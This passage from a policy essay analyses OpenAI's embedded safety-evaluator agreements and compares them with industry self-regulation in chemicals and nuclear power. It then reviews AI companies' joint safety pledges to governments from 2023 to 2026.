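| Systems | Internal code and documentation | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
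| Staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic has encouraged employees to work with METR | Employees OpenAI has approved | Researchers who can provide context |
| Publication | Broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions | No approval needed, and METR may dispute redactions | Two reports, which may explain the effect of redactions | Transluce controls the text, but can publish nothing about internal-only models |

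Neither METR nor Transluce is accepting cash from OpenAI for this work, though the company covers Transluce's computing costs and supplies devices and a workspace. Payment is therefore a minor concern with these two groups compared with control over access and publication.

The November terms on publication are better than those in OpenAI's 2025 contracts with outside testers, which required its written approval. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that OpenAI also cannot withhold information from Apollo for that reason alone, but can still refuse on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its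 work, and its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights an essential part of the agreement.

Transluce's terms are weaker. OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", a category that could cover nearly everything Transluce sees. Transluce will also have access to at least one internal-only model but may publish results only about released models. This is a serious gap, because risks from internal use are a large part of the reason for putting evaluators inside companies.

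The agreement offers a partial remedy. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can bring it disputes about access or redactions. The committee oversees the company's managers and can act on a bad report, but it is still part of OpenAI's structure, so it cannot replace outside readers.

### Talking to employees

In Japan the decisive evidence came from a man who had done the inspections and wrote to the authorities on his own initiative. Apollo's terms would make it difficult for an OpenAI employee to approach its evaluators in the same way. The evaluators can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and can suggest others. If any other employee contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program;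 researchers worry it won't be enough*.

Under a further rule, Apollo cannot publish anything based on its conversations unless it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it on the record. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If the monitoring logs are within the agreed scope, Apollo can check them and publish what it finds. If they aren't, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers only that it asked for an attestation and did not get one.

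The case for attestation is reasonable. Employees misremember and often know only part of a story, and a company should be able to correct a mistake before it appears in print. The right to report a refusal also gives OpenAI a reason to confirm true claims, because readers will suspect the worst of whatever it declines to confirm. The rule would protect the public better if OpenAI had to answer by a deadline and explain any refusal.

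The restriction on contact is harder to defend. Employees who know that the company will hear about any serious conversation will hesitate to start one, particularly in a year when OpenAI dismissed three researchers in a dispute partly about work with an outside evaluator. A company needs some control over who discusses its secrets, and METR's proposed private interviews would preserve that control if evaluators had to keep technical details confidential but were free to report misconduct.

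### The charge that OpenAI has retreated

Tomek Korbak, one of the three dismissed researchers, called Altman's September promise "an awkward overpromise" and wrote that OpenAI now hoped to drop it without anyone noticing. All three have a grievance against OpenAI, but people without one made similar objections. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read staff Slack messages.

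The critics are also right about METR's scope. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that it was narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. Mother Jones objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor, with very different amounts of time and access. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, but the differences are clear from the agreements.

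Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments as valuable work with credible partners, but his main complaint was that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo comes closest, because it will test claims about how safely OpenAI trains and uses its models. But on his reading, nobody would check whether OpenAI kept to the pause in tool use that it announced in September, or whether it applied its Preparedness Framework as written. The agreements mostly provide for better research on the company's models, which covers only part of what Altman promised.

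OpenAI replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not yet approved. Lama Ahmad, who leads the work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord.

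The point about standards is accurate. Anthropic said in September that no standards existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. But Anthropic later gave METR much wider access, a month before OpenAI's announcement, so the lack of standards does not explain why OpenAI's terms are narrower. OpenAI also had existing work to draw on. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, has published a standard called AEF-1 that Transluce will use to document its conditions, and METR published its own proposal in October.

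Security is a better defence for limiting assessors' access. Reuters reported that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, and METR now works inside both OpenAI and Anthropic. Access to Slack would also expose far more than an assessor needs. OpenAI could address much of this concern by allowing supervised searches of safety-related channels, and its protocols already provide for cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest.

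On the evidence so far, OpenAI has not met Altman's pledge as he worded it, while Anthropic has largely met its own pledge for one evaluator. It is too early to say that OpenAI has abandoned the pledge, because OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase.

Neither company has adopted anything close to the Gujarat reforms. Each still picks its own evaluators, no common pool pays them, and no second team repeats a sample of their work. Repeat checks would be harder than in Gujarat because two honest teams looking for deception in the same model might disagree, while two competent technicians at the same chimney should get roughly the same reading. But a second team could at least confirm facts such as how many training runs a company's monitors covered or how long a pause lasted.

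Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI granted or declined, and how that affected its conclusions. After the pilot, outsiders will be able to compare that list with what an OpenAI employee could have seen.

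## Sanctions for breach

A sanction is whatever a company loses for breaking a commitment. Its force depends on who imposes it, how much the company loses, how likely it is, and whether the company can escape it by leaving the scheme. Gujarat's regulator could close a factory that failed an audit, but a company that breaks a voluntary promise often risks much less.

Suppose a trade association can fine a member $50 million for breaking a code, and the member saves $10 million by breaking it. If the association detects and punishes one breach in ten, the expected fine is $5 million, and the member gains by breaking the code. If it punishes three in ten, the expected fine is $15 million, and the member does better to comply. But the member could also resign instead of paying. If membership is worth only $8 million to it, that is the most it can lose, and its expected loss falls to $2.4 million.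 A sanction therefore deters a breach only if:

*p* × min(*S*, *L*) > *g*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects and punishes the breach, *S* is the penalty, *L* is what the company would lose by leaving, and *g* is what it gains from the breach. Once *S* exceeds *L*, raising *S* further achieves nothing.

| Sanction | Who imposes it | What the company loses | Can it escape by leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
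| Expulsion | The trade association | The right to call itself a member, and the association's services | Leaving is the penalty |
| Money | A court, an association or a trustee | A fine, damages or a deposit | From an association's fine, yes, unless it paid a deposit in advance |
| Insurance terms | An insurer | Higher premiums, or its cover | Only if it can operate uninsured |
| Loss of a licence | A government | All income from the activity | Only by giving up the activity |
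| Reputation | Customers, staff, investors and the press | Sales, recruits and trust | No, but people may forget |

Expulsion removes the worst member from the only body that was monitoring it, and the association loses a fee. Losing a licence is a far harsher penalty, but officials hesitate to impose it because it also hurts workers and customers, so companies may not expect it. Bad publicity punishes a breach only if people blame the right company, and the chemical industry adopted its best-known code because the public did not distinguish between producers.

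### Responsible Care and its missing penalties

In December 1984 gas escaped from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The following year, Canadian chemical producers adopted a programme of safety principles called Responsible Care. The US trade association, by then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, launched its own version in 1988, and its members ratified it in October 1989. The association had earlier asked its members to keep the vinyl chloride results secret.

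The chemical industry's declining public image explains much of the urgency. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14%, according to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). People who did not live near a chemical plant made little distinction between companies, so careful producers suffered for careless ones. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found them only in industries that the public thought unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

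Responsible Care consisted of ten guiding principles and six codes on pollution, process safety, employees' health, distribution, customers' handling of products, and emergency planning with neighbours. Together the codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not specify the results companies had to achieve. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less office paper.

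Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had not expelled anyone for this by the time of the study. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason, because it limits how far competitors can act together to punish one another. *Voluntary Codes* notes that the programme was weaker still in some other countries, because chemical companies there could belong to the trade association without joining the programme.

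Economists would expect self-regulation without sanctions to work poorly. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, explains that the whole industry often bears the cost when one firm fails to regulate itself. Suppose cutting a corner saves a company $5 million but risks a scandal that would cost the industry $100 million. A company with 2% of the industry's sales might bear only $2 million of that, so it would gain from cutting the corner even if the scandal were certain. *Policing Pollution* (1994), an Australian study of Responsible Care, identified this collective action problem as a weakness. The worst polluters also have the most to gain from a label that makes all members look alike.

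Supporters of the programme argued, reasonably, that it could work without formal penalties. The association held thousands of meetings a year, where executives could embarrass a laggard, engineers could learn cheaper ways to cut waste, and companies could come to see a plant's neighbours as their responsibility. If the supporters were right, members would improve faster than other companies.

### What members did about pollution

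King and Lenox tested the two predictions with the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which US factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 chemical plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because a raw total of emissions would treat a pound of arsenic the same as a pound of rubbing alcohol. They based the weights on the smallest spill that companies must report to the government, which is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit, given its size and its branch of the industry, and measured how far its emissions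 were above or below that estimate.

Companies were more likely to be members if they were dirtier than others in their branch or belonged to a dirtier branch. Members also improved more slowly than non-members relative to their branches. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. The cuts came faster after 1990, but only non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto companies that had not joined.

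The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies. That method depends on companies that joined or left during the study, and few did. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier. The data therefore give good reason to doubt that the programme sped up members' progress and weaker reason to think it slowed them down.

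Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. To account for companies choosing whether to join Responsible Care, they used influences on that decision that should not directly affect pollution at a particular plant. One was conditions at the company's other plants. If local pressure forces a company to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for example, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure does not directly affect its plant in Louisiana. Another was whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

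Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference equals three to four years of that decline. This may be because membership reassured regulators and neighbours, who then put less pressure on the company.

The size of the estimate depends on the method. An earlier version of the study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, measured air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants and found no significant average effect, with a plausible range from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. The method assumes that a company does not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another, which large companies presumably sometimes do. In all versions, membership brought no sizeable cut in pollution.

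By contrast, *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66, or about 15% of the same starting rate. Even that would save about $180 million a year. A likely explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, whereas its neighbours bear most of the harm from its routine emissions. If so, the codes helped companies do what was already in their interest, and there were no penalties where their interests conflicted with the public's.

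### What certification added

The association changed the programme after the criticism. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied to Lenox that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member needed certification from an independent auditor. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

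The evidence on results is less encouraging. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no discernible average effect on emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, which covers 1,460 plants from 1995 to 2010, reports no significant effect on accidents. These studies could have missed small benefits, and companies may have begun preparing for certification before 2005, which would make the comparison less clear.

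The auditors mostly checked whether a company had a management system, and a company can have an excellent system for pursuing modest targets. Certification makes a missing system more likely to be found, which raises *p* in the formula, but a certified company can still emit as much as the law allows. Certification also does not change *L*, what a company loses by withdrawing.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

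On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. A presidential commission blamed faulty equipment and poor training and management across the industry. It called on the industry to set and police its own standards, and the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. Every American company that ran a nuclear power station joined.

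GAO's *NRC's Relationship With INPO* (1991) explains that INPO was meant to complement the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and that it set standards above the legal minimum. Teams of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities visited each plant, watched operators work and searched records for problems. The team gave its findings to the utility's chief executive in person at an exit meeting, and INPO rated the plant from 1 (best) to 5.

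Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the fullest account of how the institute used these ratings. Chief executives met privately every year and learned how each other's plants had done. The head of a poorly rated plant had to face peers who knew what the rating meant and whose own businesses his plant put at risk. Rees called this communitarian regulation and thought it was surprisingly successful at improving nuclear safety.

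Insurance gave the ratings a financial consequence. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up a mutual insurer, later called Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which asked to see INPO's evaluations of the plants it covered. Jack Devanney, a blogger who is very critical of the NRC, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. That made leaving extremely expensive, although the GAO noted that INPO had no legal authority over anyone.

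By the industry's count, unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to between one and two in 1990. This is encouraging but is weak evidence of INPO's own effect, because the NRC imposed hundreds of new requirements over the same decade. All the operators had joined INPO, so nobody can compare members with non-members as the chemical studies did. Outsiders also could not read INPO's evaluations. The GAO objected that when the NRC left a safety warning to INPO, the public lost information it would otherwise have had.

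### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest test was the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, which belonged mainly to the Philadelphia Electric Company. The best source is a confidential letter from INPO's president, Zack Pate, to a committee of the company's board, which the company's president, John Austin, forwarded to the NRC (Austin 1988).

In December 1984 INPO's team found declining performance and told the company's two most senior executives. A year later INPO rated the plant 5, and Pate wrote to the chief executive that its standards were "unacceptably low". Managers were defensive at the exit meeting, so he wrote again, sent a team back in the spring and met the executives privately. In the autumn of 1986 the rating improved to 4.

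On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut because its operators had been sleeping on shift. INPO's inspectors had not discovered this. The NRC learned it from six General Electric engineers whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had told the company's managers first, without result.

The company then blamed the operators, and INPO kept pressing the executives. In August Pate told the board's committee that the company's basic approach had not changed and was unlikely to. INPO rated the plant 5 again in September. The company refused to let INPO read its internal investigation until Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. The file contained worse allegations than managers had admitted, including that everyone in the control room had once been asleep.

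In a letter dated 11 January 1988, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He noted that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but that nobody at headquarters seemed to have faced any consequences. He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, to the other utilities that owned shares in the plant, and to the chairman of the NRC. Austin resigned on 3 February, and the chief executive, James Everett, retired in April. Three Mile Island Alert, a campaign group that compiled a chronology from press reports, attributes both departures to INPO's criticism. The NRC let the plant restart in April 1989. By then, the company put the cost of the shutdown at $300 million.

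The case shows both the strength and the limits of peer pressure. For more than two years INPO gave clear warnings and imposed its usual sanction, a humiliating rating, but little changed. The insurer was entitled to the evaluations throughout, but Pate's chronology lists no action it took. Once the government closed the plant, the directors needed approval to reopen it, and a damning letter from the industry's own experts could end careers within weeks. The NRC had also rejected the company's explanations by then, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. But the NRC might have found it harder to force out senior executives if the rest of the industry had defended them.

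Later cases suggest that INPO's influence remained uneven. Lochbaum (2008), a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, argued that because INPO's standards were higher than the NRC's, any plant that fell below the NRC's must already have failed INPO's. If INPO enforced its standards well, the NRC would rarely need to step in. But plants such as Davis-Besse in Ohio, where acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel by 2002, had to shut down for more than a year. These cases show that INPO sometimes failed, but the argument leaves out plants that improved quietly before the NRC had reason to act.

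### Shared fate as an explanation

Rees's title refers to the usual explanation for INPO's success, that each operator was a hostage to the worst of the others. A second serious accident anywhere in the country might have closed every plant. Devanney traces this shared risk to the Price-Anderson Act, under which all reactor owners contribute to the damages if one has a major accident. That explanation is probably too narrow, because in 1979 the law capped each owner's contribution at $5 million per reactor per accident. The greater danger was that the public and Congress would turn against nuclear power altogether.

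A shared danger does not by itself make a company behave. Each of fifty equal utilities would bear only about a fiftieth of the industry's loss from a scandal at its own plant, so it has the same kind of incentive that tempts a chemical company to cut corners. The danger does give the other forty-nine a reason to pay for inspectors and put pressure on a utility that cuts corners. Whether that is enough depends on whether they can see what that utility is doing and punish it.

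Responsible Care supports this reading. Chemical companies also shared a reputation, and knew it after Bhopal, but their association had no inspectors and no working penalty. King and Lenox add that there were fewer nuclear operators, that regulation softened competition between them, and that the NRC was what Rees later called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They conclude that effective self-regulation may need explicit sanctions from "informed outsiders", meaning people independent of the industry who can find out what each firm is doing.

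Comparing two industries can't show which condition mattered most, because they differ in too many ways. Japan is a better comparison because its nuclear operators were also few and had a common fate, but they did not have a regulator willing to use its power.

### Japan's voluntary severe-accident measures

In May 1992 Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission, which advised the government, judged that an accident severe enough to badly damage a reactor's core was extremely unlikely in Japan. It encouraged utilities to prepare for one voluntarily, and the ministry that regulated them asked for plans that summer. The work, which the utilities finished by 2002, included strengthening the vents that relieve pressure in a reactor's containment and adding connections so that a reactor could draw electricity from a neighbouring one.

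These were real improvements, and the companies could say they had done what they promised. But the companies had chosen the scope themselves and considered mainly failures that begin inside a plant. The tsunami of 11 March 2011 knocked out power at several Fukushima Daiichi reactors at once, leaving little power to share between them. Workers took batteries from cars to read their instruments and struggled to open the vents, and three reactors melted down.

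Utilities faced no sanction for the gap in the plans because the government had decided not to make the safety measures compulsory. An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament reported in 2012 that the utilities had lobbied against compulsory measures, fearing that new requirements would help people suing to close reactors and force utilities to stop plants for expensive alterations. The commission concluded that the regulators had come to serve the industry they were supposed to supervise. A few years before the Fukushima accident, the same regulators had learned how Tokyo Electric falsified inspection records, but they still left the measures voluntary.

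The operators did share a common fate. By May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped, including dozens that the tsunami never touched. But the shared risk could restrain operators only if they believed in it, and Japan had not had an accident like Three Mile Island to convince them. Shared risk can even encourage silence, since an operator who admits that one plant is vulnerable casts doubt on all the others.

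US operators also adopted guidelines for severe accidents voluntarily in the 1990s, and the NRC did not routinely inspect them. When the NRC checked after Fukushima, it found that some plants had kept up their guidelines and training much better than others. Yet the same companies, with the same peers and regulator, had greatly improved their daily operations. This difference supports the view that inspection backed by a possible penalty contributed more to that improvement than shared fate did.

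### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Other industries have tried to borrow the model. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reported that INPO's leaders described their methods to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the presidential commission that investigated the 2010 oil rig explosion. The commission's chapter on industry safety, *Safety is not proprietary*, called for more effective government oversight and a transformation of the oil industry's own safety culture. In a presentation at Stanford, James Ellis, who ran INPO at the time, gave reasons for caution about copying the model: nuclear power had a single transforming accident, utilities that competed little, almost identical technology, and no trade secrets to protect.

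None of those four describes frontier AI developers well. The conditions that the nuclear and chemical cases point to are somewhat more favourable:

| Condition | Responsible Care, 1990s | INPO, 1980s | Japan's severe-accident measures | Frontier AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fate | Strong for reputation | Strong, and operators believed it | Strong, but operators doubted the danger | Partial |
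| Few members | No, and most firms stayed out | Yes, all operators | Yes, all operators | Few at the frontier, but not all take part |
| Regulator in reserve | Not for the codes | Yes, with power to close plants | In law, but it chose not to act | Weak in the United States |
| Insurers with leverage | No | Yes | Little, as the state covered tsunami damage | Little |

A catastrophe caused by one AI company's model would probably bring strict laws on all AI companies. But a smaller failure can help competitors, because customers who lose confidence in one chatbot can quickly switch to another, which they could not do with a regional electricity supplier. Nuclear operators responded to their shared risk by inspecting one another, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have both written policies in which a competitor's carelessness is a reason to relax or withhold some of their own commitments.

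A handful of companies build the most capable models, so their chief executives could fit in one room and would all understand a bad report. But INPO could include every nuclear operator because each needed an NRC licence, and nobody needs a licence to train an AI model. American companies asked to accept a penalty would point to Chinese developers that are close to the frontier and whose models anyone can download. Competitors who agreed to punish one another could also face antitrust problems, as the chemical producers did, unless a government approved the scheme.

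California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual sales for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the leading companies. The European Union's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, which is large enough to matter to any of them. The White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026 carries no penalties. No American regulator can yet close an AI company's operation until its managers satisfy the regulator, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom, although Amodei's November proposal would create that power.

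**Insurers with leverage.** American reactor owners must carry liability insurance to keep their licences, so an insurer that withdraws cover can stop a plant. Frontier AI developers can train and release models without insurance. Insurers also base premiums on past claims, and there are almost none from AI catastrophes. Even if cover were compulsory, a company could lose no more than it is worth. If a company worth $300 billion risked causing $2 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most 15% of the harm, and insurers might all refuse to quote a premium that reflected the whole risk.

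AI developers could adopt one part of the nuclear arrangement without waiting for a law. On 13 November 1984 Philadelphia Electric instructed INPO to send every evaluation of its reactors to its insurer, NEIL, which had made this a condition of cover. The first damaging evaluation came a month later, and the company could not withhold it without risking its insurance. An AI company could give its outside assessors a similar standing instruction to send their complete reports to a government agency, including any passages the company removes before publication. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, the full findings go only to a committee of the board of OpenAI's own foundation. Peach Bottom's directors heard INPO's verdict in August 1987, but the two executives left only after Pate had asked for it to go to the insurer, the co-owners and the NRC.

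## AI companies' joint pledges to governments, 2023 to 2026

AI companies have justified several of their weaker promises by pointing out that a careless rival might continue anyway. The companies could remove that excuse by jointly binding themselves to the same limits. Between July 2023 and November 2026, AI companies made four joint pledges to governments. Only the 2024 Seoul pledge included a promise to hold back a dangerous model, and it let each company choose its own limit.

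### What the companies promised, and who signed

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments from AI companies. The companies agreed to test their models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), partly with outside testers, and to share information about risks with governments and one another. They also agreed to protect their model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy of the model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. Finally, they agreed to mark AI-made sound and images, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research harms to society, and develop AI for problems such as climate change.

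Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4. A company could therefore release a model as strong as GPT-4 without having committed to test it. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models stronger than each signer's own best. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

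On 21 May 2024, at a summit that South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted in Seoul, 16 companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

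The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, fits on a single page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, in areas such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking other systems.
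2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes any faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company corrects any problems.

On 9 November 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Macron, governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), commits developers to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to install mechanisms for shutting models down, including during training. All the signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them.

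| Pledge | Companies that signed | Some that did not |
|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI. July 2024: Apple | xAI, Chinese developers |
| Seoul, 2024 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu. Later: 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax, Nvidia | Apple, Alibaba, DeepSeek |
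| Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Amazon, Microsoft, Chinese developers |
| Paris, November 2026 | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia, and by most accounts Sakana AI | Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI, Chinese developers |

Accounts differ on which countries signed in Paris. The Dutch copy lists nine, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists only six of them: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), the French presidency listed the leaders of the other three, Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, among the people at the meeting, so the Dutch list may record attendance rather than signatures. The US Treasury secretary also took part, but neither the United States nor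 China signed.

Anthropic and OpenAI, two American rivals, are the only companies that signed all four pledges. Of the six companies that signed the Accord, only these two also signed the other recent pledge, in Paris.

### A score for the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues tested whether the signers of the 2023 commitments had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, taking each one word for word from the text. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

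Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, which made 480 judgements. They used only documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from the vague wording of the commitments.

The average score was 52%, according to the published abstract. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored lowest, with 13%.

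The companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that figure cannot be right. Each company could earn three points, and none of the other five earned more than two, so the total was at most 10 of 48 points, or 21%.

Some of the points were easy to earn. Every company got credit for joining an information-sharing forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models. Companies that made no audio or image models received full marks on watermarking. Without those points, the share of indicators met falls from 52% to about 49%.

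A score based on public documents measures what a company discloses as well as what it does. Suppose one company carried out 27 of the 30 actions and publicly documented 18 of them, while another carried out 18 and documented them all. Both score 60%, although the first carried out nine more. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept its promise without publishing evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required the companies to publish anything.

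They defend the method by arguing that companies that make public promises and profess transparency should be able to show what they did. Paul Milgrom's argument about hidden scores partly supports them. A company that has given its safety team real authority loses almost nothing by saying so, so its silence suggests that it has little to report. Silence about the security of model weights is much weaker evidence, because describing the defences could help a thief. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weights, so companies can evidently disclose something about this safely.

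Documents can also make a company look better than its conduct warrants. Meta earned its point for protecting children by working with two child protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The researchers had to give credit for constructive steps even where other conduct pointed the other way, because the commitment never defined what protecting children meant.

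The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better. Another possible reason is that most of the first group are very large companies, with more people to write reports.

Neither explanation shows that the pledge changed what anyone did. All 16 companies met the indicator on reporting capabilities, for example, but companies advertise what their products can do anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that six months after a pledge, signers report what they did for each commitment, which would help separate new work from old.

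### The Seoul deadline

The Seoul signers had to publish a document by a known date, so outsiders could check this promise without access to the companies. In March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, all of them among the 20 signers. The other eight signers were 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Some had an excuse. Inflection, for example, had lost most of its staff to Microsoft before it signed and was no longer competing to build the most capable models.

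The deadline probably had an effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, but the other nine companies published theirs afterwards, most of them in the last weeks before the Paris summit. This timing is better evidence that a pledge changed behaviour than anything in the 2023 scores.

xAI met the date only formally. On 10 February 2025 it published a draft that applied to unspecified future models and promised a revised version within three months. It missed that date and published the final framework in August, after it had released its next flagship model, Grok 4.

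In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The companies scored between 8% and 35%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 52%. The companies had never promised to meet these criteria, so a low score is not a breach. But almost none of them specified the capabilities at which they would pause development. A company that omits these thresholds can publish its framework on time without saying what would make it stop.

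Other Seoul promises had no deadline and are harder to enforce. The signers promised public transparency about how they carried out their frameworks, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, and published a first safety report about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was fulfilling them. Outside testers and users would have learned more from a report on the day of release, but the signers had not set a deadline for one.

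### The Accord's first weeks

The Accord's signers set no deadline for any of the four layers. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they also chose no common auditor or single testing method. The day after the signing, before any auditor had assessed anything under the Accord, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology.

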